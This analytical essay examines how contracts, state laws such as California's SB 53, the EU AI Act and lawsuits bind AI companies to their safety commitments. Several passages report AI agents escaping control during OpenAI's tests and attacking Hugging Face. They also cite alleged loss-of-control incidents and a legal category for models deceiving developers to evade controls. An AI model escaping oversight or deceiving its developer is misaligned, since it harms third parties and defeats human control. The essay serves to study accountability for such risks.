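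Clauses that allow one-sided changes weaken a contract further. If a vendor agrees to follow its safety framework "as updated from time to time", it can drop a safeguard by updating the framework and still comply with the contract. The customer can object only by leaving, if the contract lets it. A stronger clause would attach a dated copy of the framework and require both parties to sign any change. Anthropic's limits on military use had this strength, since the defence department had to negotiate over them and couldn't rewrite them alone.

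Software contracts also commonly limit a customer's claim to about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $2m a year, 250 customers of its size would have to sue and win before the vendor lost $500m. Contracts are therefore most useful for promises that matter to a large customer's own business, such as notice before the vendor retires a model or the right to test a new version first.

### The Windfall Clause

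*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract requiring any AI company that signed it to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they reached a historically unprecedented level, such as 1% of the world's economic output (more than $1 trillion a year). The money could support people who had lost their jobs to AI, among other purposes.

The contract would be with a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on, and that could sue if the company broke its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that US corporate law permits directors to sign, even though they must act in their company's interests, because the expected cost is low when such profits are unlikely, and signing could improve relations with employees, customers and governments. An earlier, shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), stresses that companies should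 sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. This addresses time inconsistency at the signing stage, since a company gives up little while the money is hypothetical.

Theory gives some reason to expect companies to join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model of companies competing to develop transformative AI. In the model, companies benefited from joining in a wide range of scenarios, joined more often when the competition was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. But Bova and colleagues note that companies must believe the commitments are credible, and a company's temptation to default is greatest once it is about to win and has to hand over the money.

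*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes the temptation to break such a contract. Suppose a company owes 10% of its profits above a threshold and is about to exceed that threshold by $500bn. Keeping the contract would cost it $50bn. If breaking it carries a 60% chance of having to pay the same amount, the expected cost is $30bn plus legal fees. Unless enforcement is almost certain, a company that cares only about money will default.

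The company could also default before the profits arrive, for instance by selling its most promising technology for a lump sum to a buyer that hasn't signed. The distributor would then have to prove what it had lost. English courts disregard possible gains that are only "remote speculation", and a judge might see trillion-dollar profits that way until shortly before they appeared. A court wouldn't force the company to break its contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith. And if the distributor had given nothing in return for the original promise, it couldn't obtain specific performance at all.

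The law student suggests several repairs, none of them foolproof. A panel of experts chosen in advance could value the loss instead of a sceptical judge. The company could promise a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money can't replace. It could also agree to regular disclosure, so that the distributor could prove a breach. A companion piece, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, recommends that the contract state its purpose and require good faith, which would make it easier to act against a company that followed the wording but defeated the purpose. The promise is easier to enforce if the profits do arrive in the signatory's own accounts, because the sum owed would then be easy to calculate and courts routinely order people to pay debts.

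OpenAI's structure used to include a promise of this kind. It capped investors' profits, and anything above the caps was to go to its non-profit. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps, as *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) explains. In their place, the non-profit received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, worries that this right rewards speed and could influence the non-profit's safety committee when it decides whether to hold back a model.

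### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI made some of its safety promises binding so that the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, would not oppose its restructuring. The main document is a six-page memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

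| Subject | OpenAI's undertaking in California | What the memorandum provides about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit appoints all directors of the business | Lasts while the non-profit holds its special Class N shares; its own board decides whether to give them up |
| Safety decisions | The business's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change in the mission |
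| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards and halt releases | Advance notice of material changes to its authority, with no minimum period |
| Independence | A second director serves only on the non-profit's board within a year | No special provision |
| Reporting | A public report on progress towards the mission at least once a year | No special provision |

The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. This is far stricter than companies' own safety policies, which their boards can rewrite alone. Some of the terms are looser, though. The non-profit could end its control of the business by giving up its Class N shares. That would probably count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice. An attorney general who objected couldn't veto the change, and would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

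Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine or deposit, so the natural remedy would be an order to comply. Such an order works well for a missing director or an unpublished report, but less well for a model OpenAI has already released. The attorney general has some further leverage, because the agreement not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, but few judges would want to undo a restructuring years later.

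The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so a user or a hacked company probably couldn't sue to enforce it. But the attorneys general can act for people who aren't parties to it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, the states could intervene if the safety committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The states would have to prove that the committee's reasons were commercial.

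Some of the memorandum's terms are also unclear. It doesn't define "safety and security issues". It gives the committee an effective right to approve the business's safety decisions, but leaves the details to a separate contract and a board document from September 2024. OpenAI has to send the contract to California's attorney general, but had not made it public as of September 2026.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. This well-known promise remains outside the binding terms. The memorandum requires the business to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the business will use. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the business's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

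Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 provisions of the agreements in September 2026. It rated five as met and presumed that another eight were met because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Its count isn't obviously unfair to OpenAI, which it criticizes, because the coalition presumed compliance with the eight provisions that it couldn't check.

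OpenAI met the clearest of the outstanding terms, a second separate director, several weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano was appointed to the non-profit's board on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page otherwise hostile to the company, acknowledges this. There is also evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested that two models be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

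The rule that directors may consider only the mission is much harder to check. Not For Private Gain rates it as potentially broken, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company resumed its cyber tests three days after the agents crashed an internal server. Those decisions look bad in hindsight, but the rule concerns the directors' reasons, and the failures could have come from poor judgement by staff without any director weighing shareholders' profits against safety.

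California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, in a complaint captioned under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Delaware's justice department served an investigative subpoena on the company a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). An investigator with subpoena power can demand documents that Not For Private Gain lacked, including the committee's contract and records of what its members knew before the attack.

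## Laws that hold companies to their own statements

Most AI companies have never had to give an attorney general undertakings like OpenAI's. But since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lets each company decide most of what its framework says.

### From safety framework to legal duty

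SB 53's main duties apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

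The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

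| What the company must provide | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| A materially changed framework, with "a justification for that modification" | Within 30 days | The public |
| A report on each new or substantially modified model, including risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | At or before release | The public |
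| A summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |

A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to keep the full version for five years. This resembles putting an unredacted risk assessment in escrow, except that the company, rather than a third party, holds the document.

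SB 53 also prohibits "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework. The ban doesn't cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". That exception applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.3-Codex, could still be liable for not following it.

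A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A company that saved $500m by skipping a safeguard would still be $499m better off after paying the maximum once. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat each day as a separate violation, but the penalty for 90 days would then be at most $90m.

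The bill was stricter at first, though less strict than SB 1047, a predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the concessions to the bill's opponents, which included dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, and adding the good-faith exception. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

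### Protection for staff

SB 53 gives legal force to reporting channels that some companies had set up voluntarily. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

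Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't have to receive it. A warning like the one that two OpenAI employees emailed to executives would reach the board within about three months if they had used the official channel, but the model might have been on sale for weeks by then.

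SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a disabled monitoring system may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered contractors, who may see as much as permanent staff do, but legislators removed that protection before passing the bill.

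### The company still writes the rules

SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards it needs. A framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, for instance, but a company might satisfy that requirement by explaining that it seldom uses any. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company with a demanding framework therefore faces more legal risk than one with an undemanding framework.

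The state also has no routine way to check whether a company follows its framework. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Its main objection is that the law secures "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance.

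The rule on changes is weaker still. Suppose a company's framework promises a six-week test by an outside laboratory before every release. On 1 March, with a model ready to sell, the company changes this to a test "where practicable". It releases the model on 2 March and publishes the new text, with its reasons, on 30 March. It appears to have met SB 53's requirements for frameworks. The law makes it more expensive to break a promise but does very little to discourage a company from amending one.

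The law would still require the company to publish a report on the model on 2 March, stating how far outside evaluators had taken part, so readers would learn that the laboratory hadn't tested it. The reasons the company published on 30 March would also have to be honest. If it wrote that the test had proved useless when it had skipped the test to save six weeks, that explanation might be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

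### Anthropic's two documents

A company can also limit its legal exposure by choosing which document to submit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose instead of designating its well-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

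| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53 and other legal requirements | A voluntary account of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research |
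| Meaning of "catastrophic risk" | Follows legal definitions where they apply | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| Safeguards | Tiers of risk, but no binding safeguards attached to them, according to Gallagher | Existing ASL-3 protections, plus delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| Penalty for not following it | Up to $1m per violation | None under the rule on frameworks, if the document stays outside it |

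Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary because it reflects the company's view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The policy adds that Anthropic wants to keep it focused on a few central measures and handle legal duties elsewhere. This reasoning has some merit, because SB 53 covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which the current policy doesn't treat as separate categories, and a model could cause $1bn of damage without threatening humanity's survival.

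Gallagher's less favourable explanation is that Anthropic reduced what the state could hold it to. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise existing practices and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Readers could reasonably have expected that policy to become the legal document. Both explanations can be right. A company's lawyers will prefer a legal document with few precise promises, and its safety staff may find it easier to write ambitious promises in a document that carries no fine.

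Anthropic said in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies' transparency commitments from being "abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards it withdrew its pause commitment, which was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented this even if Anthropic had chosen that policy as its legal framework, because the company published the new version and its reasons on the day of the change. The choice of document matters more for ordinary breaches. If Anthropic published a promised Risk Report four months late, the attorney general would have trouble seeking a penalty under a framework that didn't include the deadline.

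SB 53 still covers the voluntary policy in part, because its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them. The law also defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is one, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has published one. The statute's wording doesn't clearly settle the point.

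### New York and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares US state bills with international approaches and companies' voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed this pattern. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30m for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, lowered the penalties and brought the text close to California's law.

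The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

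| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the Code also write a framework |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | From 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Verification | No routine checks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess developers and report yearly | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models; the Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
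| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

A signatory of the European Code writes its own framework, as companies do in California. METR (2025) published a template based largely on the Code, with sections on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects to reach higher tiers of risk. The signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and any update within five business days. But the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, so a company that deletes a safeguard from its framework must still deal with the danger it addressed. A company therefore gains much less by rewriting its framework than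 it would in California.

The European penalty is also large enough to affect a company's decision. A company with €20bn in yearly turnover could be fined €600m, more than the $500m saving in the earlier examples. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

The Commission can use these powers only if it learns what has happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the duty to report incidents has important limits. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason, and it urges interpreting the Act in line with its purpose.

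### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company in San Francisco over the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face that July. The lawsuit is the most important test of whether a court will hold an AI company to its safety statements. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

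The state's case is partly about OpenAI's earlier public statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. It alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from experimental models, didn't comply with its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI resisted the investigation, answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

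One of the state's allegations is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap may narrow once both sides explain what they counted. If both figures describe the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them.

The complaint relies on two bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, and the state argues that unsafe testing of such models endangers anyone with a connected computer. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and that law's incident rules would be an awkward fit for this attack. Most of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around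 controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were designed to elicit it.

California is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is far less than SB 53's $1m, but courts can count a very large number of violations under the older law. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI's assurances about its testing probably had far fewer readers than a medical company's brochures, so the total could be much lower.

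OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it will keep working with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These measures may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they don't answer the claim that the earlier assurances were misleading.

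The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

### How deception law reaches a voluntary promise

No law required OpenAI to describe its testing environments in public, but deception law can still apply because a company that chooses to speak must not mislead people. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but not that the company intended to deceive them. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says legislators deliberately wrote the law in "broad, sweeping language" so that it could reach new kinds of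 misleading conduct.

Privacy policies are a useful precedent for holding companies to voluntary statements. In the late 1990s few American websites had a legal duty to publish one, but the Federal Trade Commission began using a national ban on deceptive practices to pursue companies that broke the policies they had published. In 1998 it accused the web host GeoCities of disclosing personal information it had promised to keep private. In 2012 it settled similar claims against Facebook with an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5bn to settle allegations that it had violated that order.

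Deception law works best on safety claims about the present. If a company says that it monitors every test and it doesn't, the statement is false when the company makes it. The law is harder to apply to promises about the future, because a company that sincerely promises to pause and changes its mind two years later usually hasn't legally deceived anyone. The attorney general would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it. Deception law can therefore punish dishonest companies, but it does little about time inconsistency, which affects honest ones too.

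Holding companies to their own statements also gives them a reason to say less. Nike had publicly defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed an activist, Marc Kasky, to sue over those statements as possible false advertising. Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report while it fought the case, which it settled in 2003 for $1.5m. In 2005 it published a new report with a list of its factories, disclosing more than before, partly because critics kept asking.

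An AI company's lawyers could respond to the OpenAI case by replacing "we monitor all tests" with "we may use monitoring where appropriate". The new sentence would be nearly impossible to violate, and readers would learn almost nothing from it. SB 53 requires the largest companies to write something about each of the ten subjects, but it doesn't prevent this kind of vagueness.

The nuisance claim doesn't have this side effect, because it doesn't depend on a promise. In 2019 three manufacturers agreed to pay $305m to settle a case in which Californian cities and counties argued that lead paint in homes was a public nuisance. If a court accepts that reckless testing of AI models is a nuisance, a company that never described its safeguards would be just as open to liability as one that described them in detail. Laws that set a minimum standard of conduct have the same advantage. By contrast,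 EPIC (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, accuses the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe, a charge that companies can avoid in future by making their advertising less reassuring.

### Statements to investors

Under the US Securities Act, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement or misleading omission in its registration document, without proving that it intended to deceive them. This rule covers Anthropic's statements to investors about its AI research threshold if they are part of that document. For most statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

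Regulators can also bring claims over statements about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200m to settle claims by the Securities and Exchange Commission that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft. But the law compensates investors for financial losses. If an AI company drops an expensive safeguard and its shares rise, its shareholders have lost nothing, even if the company has put other people in danger. Courts also tend to dismiss general claims, such as a commitment to the highest standards, as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

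### Proposals for federal law

A national law could replace the state rules or build on them. Gallagher reports that the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress adopted them in that form, SB 53 might no longer require developers to follow a framework, because the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

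Other proposals would add outside checks. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. A company that released an untested model would be fined at least $1m a day, so after two days it would owe more than SB 53's maximum for one violation. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

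Anthropic has asked for more regulation as its models have improved. In December 2025 it wanted "flexible, lightweight requirements" for transparency and an explicit ban on lying about compliance. Its June 2026 proposal included licensing evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). Under that proposal, federal law would override state law only in the specific areas Congress chose to regulate, such as tests for catastrophic risk, and complying with federal law would not protect a company from claims under other state laws. That last condition matters because a broad federal law could otherwise end deception cases like California's.

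### The case against binding rules

A technical rule may be out of date before it takes effect. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already has this weakness, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who argues that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to identify the best ones.

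Ball's argument is stronger against detailed tests than against general duties. A rule that names a particular benchmark may be useless within a year, but a ban on lying about tests, or on weakening a safeguard without 90 days' notice, would work equally well for next year's models. The European approach avoids much of the problem by putting the duty to reduce risk in the Act and leaving most of the technical detail to a Code that officials can revise more easily.

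Compliance also costs money, and it takes a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. If a developer needs 20 people at $400,000 each to satisfy these laws, it will spend $8m a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company just above California's $500m threshold, but 0.04% for one with revenue of $20bn. Some of those people would otherwise be doing safety research. A single incident may also require separate reports to California, New York and the EU, with different deadlines and definitions. A common reporting form would remove some of this work, and SB 53 already lets California accept equivalent federal incident rules in place of its own.

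The most serious objection to these laws is that officials could misuse them for political ends. An official who can punish an AI company for unsafe conduct may punish it for something else. According to Judge Lin, the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general, an elected politician, can seek penalties. He could pursue a company that his voters dislike, or leave alone one that employs many of them. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out doesn't show that political misuse occurred in its case, but nothing in the statute would make such misuse easy to detect.

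Legislators can limit the danger of officials abusing such a law by giving them few powers, as California did. SB 53 doesn't let anyone block a model, it caps each penalty, and it requires the attorney general to prove his case to a judge. Those limits protect companies from vindictive officials, but they also give well-meaning officials little leverage. Larger penalties would be less open to abuse if an independent evaluator first had to find a violation under published criteria and the attorney general had to explain in writing any decision not to act on that finding.
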